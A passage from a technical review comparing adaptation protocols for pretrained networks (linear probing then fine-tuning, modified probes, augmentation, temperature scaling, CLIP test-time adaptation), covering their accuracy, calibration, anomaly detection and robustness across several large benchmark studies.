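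### What the modified probes changed on real tasks

The gains were clearest on CIFAR-10. The last three columns of the table show LP+FT with a modified probe, and calibration is again 100 minus the error.

| Score on CIFAR-10 (%) | FT | LP+FT | With VAT | With UDP | With averaged probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 95.4 | 94.4 | 96.1 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| OOD accuracy | 87.5 | 86.8 | 89.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
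| Accuracy, first corruption set | 74.3 | 69.2 | 74.4 | 70.3 | 70.3 |
| Accuracy, second corruption set | 75.5 | 67.9 | 73.2 | 69.9 | 69.3 |
| Adversarial accuracy | 2.31 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Calibration, ID | 96.7 | 95.2 | 92.9 | 96.7 | 96.8 |
| Calibration, first corruption set | 83.6 | 78.5 | 83.6 | 84.7 | 83.9 |
| Calibration, second corruption set | 84.5 | 77.2 | 82.8 | 84.8 | 82.9 |
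| Calibration, OOD | 92.3 | 88.6 | 91.8 | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| Anomaly detection (AUROC) | 100.0 | 65.1 | 82.8 | 95.6 | 92.7 |

VAT almost closed the gap with fine-tuning in corruption accuracy, but it made calibration on clean images worse by more than two points. UDP matched fine-tuning's calibration in all four conditions but was still four to six points behind it in corruption accuracy, so a developer would have to choose between the two methods.

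The features moved about as far with the modified probes as without them. CKA was between 0.776 and 0.785 for all four versions of LP+FT, so better preservation of the pretrained features doesn't explain the gains.

The repair was much less effective on the larger network, ResNet-101, where LP+FT scored 80.3% for calibration on the first corruption set and plain fine-tuning scored 84.3%. The best of ten modified versions reached only 81.3%.

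On DomainNet, the modified probes raised ID accuracy by about half a point and corruption accuracy by up to two points, but hardly changed OOD accuracy. UDP made OOD calibration worse, by about five points using the appendix's figure for LP+FT or 14 using the main table's. The paper's two tables are inconsistent, and the appendix's figure fits the other rows better. On Living17, where LP+FT was already strong, most scores changed by less than a point, but averaged probes lowered OOD accuracy by one point and adversarial accuracy by almost three.

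### Adding image augmentation

In their 2022 workshop paper, Trivedi and colleagues also tested seven kinds of image augmentation at different stages of training. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, and RandAug, which applies randomly chosen changes, improved most scores. MixUp and CutMix, which combine different images and their labels, often made results worse. Using CutMix in the fine-tuning stage of LP+FT cut OOD accuracy from 86.6% to 79.4%, but using it in the probing stage, followed by ordinary fine-tuning, raised OOD accuracy to 87.5%.

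The team then combined VAT during probing with augmentation during fine-tuning:

| Protocol on CIFAR-10 | OOD accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%, lower is better) | Anomaly detection (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP+FT | 86.6 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 64.5 |
| LP+FT with VAT | 89.1 | 74.4 | 16.5 | 87.1 |
| LP+FT with AugMix | 89.1 | 78.3 | 10.9 | 80.7 |
| LP+FT with both | 91.3 | 81.4 | 8.2 | 92.5 |
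| FT with AugMix | 86.3 | 81.4 | 8.9 | 100.0 |

The combination raised OOD accuracy by almost five points and cut calibration error by more than half. VAT and AugMix contributed equally to the accuracy gain, but AugMix alone produced most of the improvement in calibration.

The last row is the fairest comparison, because fine-tuning also benefits from AugMix. With AugMix in both, the two protocols had the same corruption accuracy, and their calibration errors differed by less than a point, which is within the variation between the team's two papers. LP+FT with both repairs kept a five-point lead in OOD accuracy. The combination therefore removed the trade-off on this task, mainly by making LP+FT as safe as augmented fine-tuning. RandAug gave similar results, with an OOD accuracy of 92.2% and a calibration error of 9.0%. Some of RandAug's changes, such as brightness and contrast, resemble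 the test corruptions, which may have helped its corruption score.

Adding VAT to AugMix didn't help on DomainNet. The 2023 paper reports an OOD accuracy of 80.8% for LP+FT with AugMix alone and 80.2% with both, and corruption accuracy on sketches was also slightly lower with both. AugMix is easy to try on a new task, but most of the evidence for adding VAT comes from CIFAR-10.

### The size of the final layer

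Before any fine-tuning, the modified probes also raised linear probing's calibration on CIFAR-10's first corruption set from 83.0% to between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy on those images changed by less than two points. VAT lowered calibration on clean images. A probe that had simply become less confident about everything would show much the same pattern.

Smaller weights could have this effect. Averaging several probes that point in different directions produces a probe with smaller weights, and VAT discourages large weights because they make predictions change quickly as the features move. Trivedi and colleagues don't report the size of their probes' weights, so this is only a possibility, but it would connect their repair to Tomihari and Sato's explanation.

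Probing enlarges the head's weights because larger weights can lower the cross-entropy loss even when the model's answer is already right. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a score of 2 and the other class 0, so its confidence is 88% and its loss is 0.127. Doubling the head's weights doubles the scores, which raises the confidence to 98% and lowers the loss to 0.018. The head grows more during probing than during fine-tuning because only fine-tuning can also change the features to reduce the loss.

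Tomihari and Sato use the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to work out what a large head does to later fine-tuning. The NTK describes how a training step on one example changes the model's output on another, assuming that the weights stay close to their starting values. For a model $f(x) = V\phi(x) + b$, with head $V$ and features $\phi$, it splits into two parts:

$$\Theta^f(x, x_i) = P(x, x_i) + F(x, x_i)$$

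$$P(x, x_i) = \big(\langle\phi_0(x), \phi_0(x_i)\rangle + 1\big)I_C$$

$$F(x, x_i) = V_0\,\frac{\partial\phi_0(x)}{\partial\theta^\phi}\,\frac{\partial\phi_0(x_i)}{\partial\theta^\phi}^{\!\top} V_0^\top$$

The subscript 0 marks values at the start of fine-tuning, $\theta^\phi$ are the extractor's parameters, and $I_C$ is the identity matrix for $C$ classes. $P$ describes the effect of changing the head and depends only on the pretrained features. $F$ describes the effect of changing the features and contains the starting head $V_0$ twice.

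Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the correct answer for training example $i$ and the predicted probabilities, and $\eta$ the learning rate. After one step on all $N$ examples, the scores and features have changed by

$$f(x) - f_0(x) = \eta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(P(x,x_i) + F(x,x_i)\big)\delta_i$$

$$\phi(x) - \phi_0(x) = \eta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Theta^\phi(x,x_i)\,V_0^\top\delta_i$$

where $\Theta^\phi$ is the corresponding kernel for the features. Doubling $V_0$ doubles the change in the features for given errors, but it quadruples the part of the change in the scores that comes through $F$. The model can therefore reach the same scores with roughly half as much movement in its features. Probing also makes the errors $\delta_i$ smaller, which reduces the movement further.

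These equations describe a single step near the starting weights, so they may not hold over longer training. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* reports a simulation in which probing first only delayed feature distortion.

### Results on thirteen text datasets

Tomihari and Sato tested the explanation by adapting RoBERTa to tasks such as answering yes-or-no questions and judging the sentiment of reviews. On RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the head's norm (its overall size) was 0.8 after fine-tuning and 28.6 after LP+FT. The features moved 21.2 units under fine-tuning and 3.3 under LP+FT. On Amazon reviews, fine-tuning gave a norm of 0.9 and moved the features 19.8 units, while LP+FT gave a norm of 121 and moved them 2.2 units.

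They also multiplied the starting head by factors from 0.1 to 100 before fine-tuning. Larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes, except on CB, a dataset with only 225 training examples. Because this experiment changed the size of the head directly, it is stronger evidence than the comparison between protocols.

Smaller feature changes brought only modest gains in accuracy. LP+FT beat fine-tuning on five of eight standard benchmarks, lost on two and tied on one. For OOD data, models trained on Amazon reviews were tested on three other sentiment datasets, where LP+FT averaged 57.1% and fine-tuning 56.4%. LoRA without probing averaged 58.3%. Probing before LoRA lowered that average to 54.8%, although the features changed much less.

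The calibration results give the explanation mixed support. The table shows expected calibration error on ID test data, before and after temperature scaling. The last two columns are averages over the eight benchmarks.

| Protocol | RTE: before | RTE: after | BoolQ: before | BoolQ: after | Average: before | Average: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 21.2 | 5.1 | 13.6 | 1.8 | 14.1 | 6.2 |
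| LP+FT | 21.7 | 5.5 | 18.9 | 2.4 | 15.3 | 6.5 |
| LoRA | 11.9 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 1.5 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| LP, then LoRA | 18.1 | 5.7 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 13.7 | 6.0 |

With LoRA, probing first made calibration worse on all eight benchmarks, as the explanation predicts. With full fine-tuning, the difference was much smaller. On RTE, the LP+FT head was about 36 times as large as the head from fine-tuning alone, but the calibration errors differed by only half a point. A score is the product of the head and the features, so fine-tuning can make a model overconfident through its features even if the head stays small.

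### What temperature scaling can repair

Dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ has the same effect as shrinking the head after training, since

$$\frac{f(x)}{T} = \frac{V}{T}\,\phi(x) + \frac{b}{T}$$

Take a model that gives three classes the scores 4, 2 and 0:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability, $T = 1$ | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Score divided by 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
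| Probability, $T = 2$ | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

The confidence drops from 87% to 67%, but class A still has the highest probability, so the predicted label stays the same.

In Tomihari and Sato's experiments, temperature scaling cut the average error of every protocol to between 6.0% and 6.5%, which removed almost all of the difference between them. But the method needs enough held-out data. On WSC, which had 56 validation examples, it raised the error of LP+FT from 6.4% to 8.0%.

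All of these test sets were in-distribution, and the same temperature can fail on OOD data. Suppose the model is right on 66.5% of held-out ID examples with the scores above. A temperature of 2 then makes its confidence match its accuracy. If it is right on only 45% of OOD examples with the same scores, its confidence on them is still more than 21 points too high. Correcting that would take a temperature of about 5.9, which would make its confidence on ID data much too low. The developer would also need labelled OOD data to find that temperature.

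Lehmann and colleagues tested probes on satellite and aerial images. They fitted the temperature on 400 clean images per dataset, but neither this nor averaging several models made up for the loss of calibration under simulated shifts. A Gaussian-process probe, which is designed to make less confident predictions on inputs far from its training data, roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

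Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models remained so overconfident that a rule for withholding uncertain answers let nearly all their answers through. Lehmann and colleagues also cite Ovadia and colleagues, who found that temperature scaling often fails under even moderate shifts. Good calibration after scaling on ID data is therefore weak evidence that a model will be safe on unfamiliar data.

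### What neither explanation accounts for

The size of the head can't directly explain why LP+FT was less accurate than fine-tuning on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, because scaling all the scores by the same factor doesn't change the predicted labels. It could contribute indirectly, by keeping the features from changing as much as the task requires, but that is the original idea about feature change and would need its own test.

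It also doesn't fully explain the poor calibration. Tomihari and Sato found that the head usually stays about the same size during the fine-tuning stage of LP+FT. If that also holds for image networks, linear probing and LP+FT had heads of similar size on CIFAR-10. Yet linear probing was better calibrated on corrupted images, at 83.0% against 78.5%, so something in the fine-tuning stage must have made the network more overconfident. A large head might amplify small changes in the features, as the NTK analysis suggests, but nobody has shown that this happened on CIFAR-10. On Living17, LP+FT was better calibrated than both other protocols on clean and corrupted images, which a large head alone wouldn't explain.

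The improvement in anomaly detection is also hard to explain. UDP raised LP+FT's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 65.1% to 95.6% without changing its ID accuracy or how far its features moved. A smaller head would lower confidence on both normal images and anomalies, leaving their ranking mostly unchanged. Simplicity bias is a slightly better explanation, because a classifier that uses more features has more ways to detect an anomaly. But the dominoes experiment included no anomalies, so it can't confirm this.

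The modified probes gave no useful protection against attacks on CIFAR-10, where adversarial accuracy stayed below 0.3%. VAT and UDP train the classifier to tolerate small changes to the features, but an attacker who changes the pixels can probably move the features much further.

One experiment could help separate the two explanations. A researcher could train an ordinary probe and a modified one on CIFAR-10, rescale both heads to the same size, fine-tune each with the same settings, and compare all ten scores. If the modified probe lost its advantage, head size would be the likely cause. If it kept its advantage, the features the probe relies on would matter more.

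## Three large studies of whether one metric can stand in for another

Joint testing would be unnecessary if one metric reliably predicted the others. Trivedi and colleagues tested only three tasks, which is too few to show whether any metric does this. Three much larger studies provide more evidence, although two of them are from 2022 and cover an earlier generation of networks.

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 image networks. They used nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet and grouped 36 datasets into ten tasks. Datasets within a task share the same classes but differ in style or origin. The team adapted each network to one dataset and tested it on others from the same task, which gave 172 pairs of training and OOD data. They trained on the full dataset, 100 examples per class or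 ten per class, and either fine-tuned the whole network or trained only the head. They didn't try LP+FT. Besides accuracy, they measured calibration error, accuracy on corrupted images, accuracy under attack and "invariance". To measure invariance, they used an algorithm to split the test data into two groups and scored the network on how much its behaviour differs between them.

Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *PLEX*, tried to build a model that does well on everything. They call a model reliable if it handles uncertainty, generalises robustly and adapts efficiently to new data. They tested this with ten types of task on 40 datasets of images and text:

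- for uncertainty, calibration, anomaly detection, withholding doubtful answers, and matching the disagreement among human labellers;
- for robust generalisation, performance on ID data, on inputs of a new kind and on subpopulations;
- for adaptation, learning from a few examples, calibration and anomaly detection after doing so, and choosing which examples people should label next.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 ImageNet classifiers, most of them used as published, on nine "quality dimensions". (Lehmann and colleagues' study of satellite imagery is a different paper with the same short title.) Of the three studies, only Plex covers anomaly detection.

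### What predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data

Wenzel and colleagues used rank correlation, which is 1 if two metrics put the networks in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. They calculated it separately for each pair of datasets and then averaged, giving each of the ten tasks equal weight:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10}\frac{1}{|T_t|}\sum_{i\in T_t}\rho_i$$

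where $\rho_i$ is the rank correlation for dataset pair $i$ and $T_t$ is the set of pairs in task $t$.

ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy better than any other metric that needs only ID data, with a moderate average correlation of 0.49. If the scores were normally distributed, the network with the higher ID accuracy would also have the higher OOD accuracy in about two out of three pairs.

Accuracy on corrupted images came close, with a correlation of 0.44, but it added almost no information beyond ID accuracy. The team fitted a line predicting OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, much as for effective robustness, and correlated each metric with what the line left unexplained. The correlation for corruption accuracy fell to 0.01. A developer who expects fog should still test on foggy images, but the result poorly predicts how the network will handle sketches or a new hospital's scans.

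Accuracy under attack also added nothing, but the attacks were very weak. The straight-line distance between the original and altered images was at most 0.02. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a typical 224-by-224 image by the PixMix suite's limit of 2/255 gives a distance of about 3. An attack of 0.02 probably changes the answer mainly on images that the network had almost misclassified, so the result may not hold for stronger attacks.

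Accuracy on other out-of-distribution (OOD) data predicted performance on OOD data better than any in-distribution metric did. A developer with adaptation data from one hospital would therefore learn more from testing the model on a labelled sample from a second hospital than from testing it on artificially corrupted images from the first.

### How much the answer depends on the data and the models

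The average of 0.49 covers very different cases. In DomainNet and Office-Home, another collection of objects in several styles, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy along a clear curve. In SVIRO, a set of simulated images of car interiors, many networks had nearly the same ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracies. In Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations, the networks either failed at the new location or had OOD accuracies with no clear relation to their ID accuracies. But Wenzel and colleagues never saw OOD accuracy systematically fall as ID accuracy rose, so improving ID accuracy was still a reasonable strategy.

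The relationship between ID calibration and OOD accuracy even changed direction between datasets. Networks with better ID calibration tended to have higher OOD accuracy on Terra Incognita but lower OOD accuracy on FMoW, a satellite dataset. A developer therefore couldn't rely on ID calibration to choose the network with the best OOD accuracy.

The better protocol also depended on the amount of training data. With the full datasets, fine-tuning the whole network was more accurate on most tasks than training only the head. With ten examples per class, training only the head was more accurate on 40% of tasks.

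The choice of models can also change a result. Hesse and colleagues found that convolutional networks that resisted attacks better tended to be less robust to corruption and new styles of image, while transformers, which use attention instead of convolutions, tended to be more robust to both if they resisted attacks better. They also re-examined an earlier claim that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, improves calibration. In three convolutional networks like those in the earlier work, average calibration error fell from 0.27 to 0.09. In a broader set of 11 models, with a slightly different measure, it rose by about a fifth, though this increase wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level.

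### No good substitute for measuring calibration

All three studies found calibration the hardest property to infer from other measurements. Wenzel and colleagues used factor analysis, a method for explaining many correlated scores with a few underlying quantities. One factor covered ID accuracy, log-likelihood (which is higher when the model gives the correct class a higher probability) and accuracy under attack. OOD results, calibration and invariance each had a separate factor.

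Calibration on ID data also predicted calibration on OOD data poorly, and of all the metrics it carried over least well. Calibration on corrupted images predicted OOD calibration noticeably better than calibration on clean images did, which is a good reason to run the corruption tests even though they add little information about OOD accuracy.

Tran and colleagues asked whether a model's loss on its pretraining data predicts how well it will do after adaptation. The loss correlated strongly with most of their measures, the exception being calibration. For anomaly detection, the correlation was 0.99.

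Hesse and colleagues report these rank correlations over all 326 models:

| Quality dimension | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | | −0.12 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.44 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Corruption robustness | 0.62 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| OOD robustness | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Class balance | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Object focus | 0.72 | 0.09 (not significant) |
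| Shape bias | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Number of parameters | 0.31 | 0.11 (borderline) |

Class balance is high when a model's accuracy and confidence are similar across classes. Object focus is high when changing the background lowers accuracy only a little. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when its texture suggests another class. Each of the three robustness scores is accuracy on altered or unfamiliar images divided by accuracy on clean images, so the 0.35 for OOD robustness isn't comparable with Wenzel and colleagues' 0.49.

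Every correlation with accuracy is favourable except the one with model size, since larger models cost more to run. Hesse and colleagues conclude that most of the dimensions improve together and that trade-offs are few. Calibration is an exception, because models with greater OOD robustness, class balance or shape bias tend to be worse calibrated. Positive numbers in the last column indicate this relationship.

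Vision-language models may account for part of this. In 24 comparisons with standard models, their OOD robustness was higher (1.00 versus 0.56), but their calibration error was more than seven times as high. These models classified each image by comparing it with the class names, without training on ImageNet's labels, so the result may not hold after fine-tuning.

### Whether one model can do well throughout

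Tran and colleagues added two things to pretrained transformers, ViT for images and T5 for text. The first was BatchEnsemble, which averages the predictions of several networks that share most of their weights. Each network has only a small set of its own weights, so the ensemble takes far less compute to train than several full networks. The second was a new final layer. For images, this layer estimates how noisy the label is likely to be for each input. For text, it is a Gaussian-process layer, similar to the probe that Lehmann and colleagues tested.

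The image version of Plex used BatchEnsemble in both pretraining and fine-tuning. The text version started from ordinary T5 checkpoints and received both additions only during fine-tuning, so it is closer to a change in how a pretrained model is adapted. Plex is "one model" only in the sense that it follows one recipe. The team fine-tuned a separate copy for each dataset but didn't redesign the method or its uncertainty score for each test.

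Plex had the best average rank of the versions they compared, over 139 image metrics and 54 text metrics. On images, it roughly halved calibration error on ID data and reduced it by about three points on OOD data. It wasn't best at everything, as these examples show:

| Test | Plex (%) | Best alternative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grading retina scans, accuracy | 90.0 | 91.6, ensemble of older networks without pretraining |
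| Spotting requests far outside a chatbot's services, AUROC | 99.7 | 99.9, BatchEnsemble alone |
| Spotting unsupported requests close to those services, AUROC | 89.0 | 91.7, dropout at test time |

The retina result is the most worrying of these because reliability matters most for medical scans. Tran and colleagues suggest that the scans look too different from the pretraining images for pretraining to help. LP+FT has a similar limit.

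Much of Plex's strength also came from size. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, the largest Plex scored an AUROC of 95.4%, a network of the same size without the additions scored 92.9%, and the smallest Plex scored 86.4%. With ImageNet as the normal data and photographs of places as the anomalies, the additions raised the score by only 0.3 points. The text tasks were all classification, such as labelling toxic comments, and none tested refusals.

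Hesse and colleagues looked for training methods that improve many dimensions at once. The most promising was self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels, followed by full fine-tuning on ImageNet. They compared models trained this way with supervised models of the same or a similar architecture, and did the same for self-supervised models with only a linear probe:

| Average score | Supervised (13 models) | Self-supervised, then LP | Supervised (25 models) | Self-supervised, then FT |
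|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| OOD robustness | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0047 | 0.0029 | 0.0034 | 0.0045 |
| Class balance | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Object focus | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Shape bias | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

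Fine-tuned self-supervised models had better average scores on every measure except calibration, but neither the change in calibration nor the gain in corruption robustness was statistically significant. The calibration figures are small partly because the measure combines ordinary expected calibration error with a version that averages over all 1,000 classes, so they aren't comparable with the percentages in other studies.

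The two halves of the table contain different models, so the table doesn't directly compare linear probing with fine-tuning. Self-supervised models also tend to have more pretraining data, which Hesse and colleagues suggest is a likely reason for the gains. The table therefore supports choosing a fine-tuned self-supervised model over a supervised one, but we can't tell from it how much of the benefit comes from the protocol.

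### Combining nine dimensions in one score

To rank the models, Hesse and colleagues introduced the QUBA score (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy). It measures how far a model is from the average model on each dimension, in standard deviations, and takes a weighted mean:

$$\text{QUBA} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i}\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,\frac{s_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's score on dimension $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation over the 326 models, excluding the top and bottom 10%. The sign is reversed for calibration error and the number of parameters, because lower is better for both. The three kinds of robustness each have a weight of 1/3, object focus and shape bias each have a weight of 1/2, and every other dimension has a weight of 1, so the weights add up to 6.

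ViT-b/16, a widely used transformer trained on ImageNet with labels, works out like this:

| Dimension | Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance from mean (positive is better) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 1/3 | −0.03 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 1/3 | 0.19 |
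| OOD robustness | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.15 | −0.07 | 1/3 | −0.02 |
| Calibration error | 0.0034 | 0.0045 | 0.0027 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Class balance | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Object focus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1/2 | 0.00 |
| Shape bias | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 1.13 | 1/2 | 0.56 |
| Parameters (millions) | 86 | 55 | 43 | −0.72 | 1 | −0.72 |

The contributions add up to 1.22, and dividing by 6 gives 0.20, which matches the published score and ranks the model 124th. The model's size lowers its score a lot, since without the last row the score would be $1.94/5$, or about 0.39.

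Unlike an average rank, QUBA keeps the size of each difference, and a model's score doesn't change when someone adds new models. Hesse and colleagues recalculated the means and standard deviations from five random samples of 100 models, and the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.97.

But a large gain on one dimension can hide a large loss on another. Hiera-B-Plus has the second-best score of all 326 models, even though its calibration error is about three standard deviations worse than average. Its class balance, more than five standard deviations better than average, outweighs that loss. That ranking would be a poor guide for someone who needs trustworthy confidence estimates. They could give calibration a higher weight, but setting a minimum standard for it would be safer.

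The score is also sensitive to how the metrics are distributed. When Hesse and colleagues switched to a stronger attack, most models' adversarial robustness fell close to zero and the standard deviation shrank to 0.03, so one adversarially trained model with a robustness of 0.74 was about 23 standard deviations above the mean. The top five models were all adversarially trained, even though their accuracy on clean images was below average.

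### Correlation across models and change within one

Someone choosing a protocol usually already has a pretrained network and wants to know how its other properties will change if a new protocol makes it more accurate. They can't infer this from a correlation across hundreds of models, because those models also differ in architecture, size and pretraining data.

Across all 326 models in Hesse and colleagues' study, accuracy and adversarial robustness have a correlation of +0.44. But when they compared 11 models with adversarially trained counterparts, the adversarially trained models had higher robustness (0.52 versus 0.12) and lower accuracy (0.74 versus 0.82). So although more accurate models tend to be more robust, using adversarial training to make a model more robust lowers its accuracy.

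A change can also barely affect accuracy while making another property much worse. A longer, modernised training recipe raised the average accuracy of 19 models from 0.79 to 0.80 but lowered their corruption robustness from 0.50 to 0.06, even though the two properties have a correlation of +0.62 across all models. The fall is surprisingly steep for a recipe that includes data augmentation, so the evaluation is worth checking for a fault. Both examples concern how the models were trained on ImageNet, not how they were later adapted.

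The same thing can happen with adaptation protocols. Suppose a researcher adapts three networks with two protocols, P and Q, and gets these invented scores:

| Network | Accuracy with P | Anomaly detection with P | Accuracy with Q | Anomaly detection with Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70 | 60 | 73 | 56 |
| Medium | 80 | 70 | 83 | 66 |
| Large | 90 | 80 | 93 | 76 |

Across all six models, the rank correlation between accuracy and anomaly detection is +0.83. But switching from P to Q raises accuracy by three points on every network and lowers anomaly detection by four points. A researcher who saw only the correlation would expect the switch to improve both.

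To see why, write the accuracy of network $i$ under protocol $p$ as $q_i + \alpha_p$ and its anomaly detection score as $q_i + \beta_p$, leaving out constants. Here $q_i$ is the network's general quality, and $\alpha_p$ and $\beta_p$ are the effects of the protocol. If every network gets every protocol, then

$$\text{Cov}(\text{accuracy}, \text{anomaly detection}) = \text{Var}(q) + \text{Cov}(\alpha, \beta)$$

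In the example, the first term is 66.7 and the second is −3. The differences between the networks are so large that they hide the trade-off between the protocols. Such masking is more likely when a collection of models is more varied.

Trivedi and colleagues' ResNet-101 results show a real trade-off of this kind, since LP+FT was more accurate than linear probing on OOD data but worse at anomaly detection. This is compatible with the near-perfect correlation that Tran and colleagues found between pretraining loss and anomaly detection, because two adaptation protocols that start from the same checkpoint have the same pretraining loss, which therefore can't help anyone choose between them.

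Wenzel and colleagues avoided a similar mistake with datasets. Pooling easy and hard datasets would have made every metric look correlated with every other, so they calculated each correlation within a single pair of datasets. But within each pair they still pooled architectures, augmentations and fine-tuning methods. Their finding that accuracy and robustness rarely conflict therefore applies to the whole mixture, and the pooling could hide a conflict between two protocols.

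Their experiments could probably test this directly, because they include the same architectures trained on the same datasets in two ways, updating either the whole network or just the head. A researcher could subtract one method's scores from the other's for each pair of runs that differ only in method, then correlate the differences. The paper compares the two methods only on accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the more accurate method was also better calibrated or harder to attack.

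## Vision-language models adapted by prompts or during testing

Developers can adapt a vision-language model such as CLIP without changing its original weights, so researchers can test many methods on the same network. This makes trade-offs between methods easier to see than in a mixture of hundreds of models.

### How CLIP classifies images, and how to adapt it

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's vector $v$ with the vector $t_k$ of a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The probability of class $k$ is

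$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\cos(v, t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\cos(v, t_j)/\tau)}$$

where $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.01. Dividing by such a small number magnifies small differences. If one description matches the image better than another by just 0.01, its probability is 2.7 times as high. CLIP needs no labelled images of the task for any of this.

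Prompt tuning for CLIP replaces the words "a photo of a" with trainable vectors. CoOp, a widely used version, typically learns these vectors from 16 labelled images per class. MaPLe also adds trainable vectors to CLIP's image encoder. A developer can put the learned vectors in front of the names of classes that weren't in the training data.

Test-time adaptation uses unlabelled test images. Episodic methods adapt the model to each image and reset it before the next. Online methods process a stream of images and use information from earlier images on later ones, for example by storing the features of images that the model classified confidently.

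The first episodic method for CLIP was test-time prompt tuning (TPT). It makes 64 versions of the test image, 63 with AugMix and one only lightly altered, and keeps those whose predictions have the lowest entropy, meaning the model is most certain about them. TPT averages these predictions and adjusts the prompt to lower the entropy of the average. It then classifies the lightly altered version with the new prompt. On 1,000 ImageNet images, TPT needed about six times the time and ten times the memory of unmodified CLIP.

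### Small gains in accuracy

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran eight episodic and seven online methods under the same conditions in *The Illusion of Progress?*. Most earlier papers had copied other methods' published results, which often came from different checkpoints, prompts or test procedures. The team gave every method the same text prompt, used the same altered images for all episodic methods and showed the online methods the test images in the same order. The 15 datasets were ImageNet, four of its variants and ten specialised collections, including aircraft, flowers, textures (DTD) and satellite images (EuroSAT).

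With CLIP's ResNet-50, average accuracy on the specialised datasets was 55.8% without adaptation and 57.8% with TPT. None of the six later episodic methods tested on this network beat TPT. Online methods did a little better, and ECALP had the highest average at 59.4%. On ImageNet and its variants, the average was 44.2% without adaptation, 47.2% with TPT and 48.1% with the best online method, BoostAdapter.

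"Illusion" is too strong a word for some of the other results. With the ViT-B/32 transformer, TPT raised the ImageNet average from 50.7% to 53.1%, while ZERO, a later episodic method, reached 55.8%, more than twice the gain. ZERO chooses an answer without any training, by taking a vote among the model's most confident predictions for different versions of an image.

The gains also depended on the starting model. On SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP but trained with a different loss, TPT was the only episodic method that raised average accuracy on the specialised datasets, and only by 0.2 points. In most cases, adapting a model that already had a CoOp prompt helped less than adapting plain CLIP. On TeCoA, a version of CLIP trained to resist attacks, five of the six episodic methods lowered accuracy.

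### What the episodic methods cost

The first three columns below are averages over the specialised datasets with ResNet-50. The last column is accuracy on attacked ImageNet images with the transformer ViT-B/16.

| Episodic method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%, lower is better) | Anomaly detection (AUROC, %) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP unchanged | 55.8 | 5.7 | 66.2 | 0.0 |
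| TPT | 57.8 | 11.3 | 64.6 | 0.0 |
| C-TPT | 57.4 | 6.6 | 65.6 | 0.0 |
| RLCF | 57.1 | 20.3 | 62.1 | 0.0 |
| MTA | 56.8 | 12.2 | 63.5 | 25.2 |
| ZERO | 55.8 | not measured | 63.6 | 38.9 |
| TPS | 56.9 | 21.2 | 65.1 | 0.0 |
| R-TPT | 56.4 | 11.3 | 63.6 | 38.6 |

TPT gained two points of accuracy but doubled the calibration error. RLCF and TPS gained less accuracy and more than tripled the error. Calibration worsened more on ImageNet and four of its variants, where TPT raised the average error from 6.1% to 16.4% and TPS raised it to 36.5%. C-TPT, which adds a calibration term to TPT, stayed closest to CLIP's original calibration, but it still doubled the error on these five datasets.

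The averages don't show that TPT lowered calibration error on three of the ten specialised datasets, including pets, where it fell from 5.6% to 3.9%. CLIP was probably underconfident on these three. On textures, TPT raised the error from 8.8% to 25.2%.

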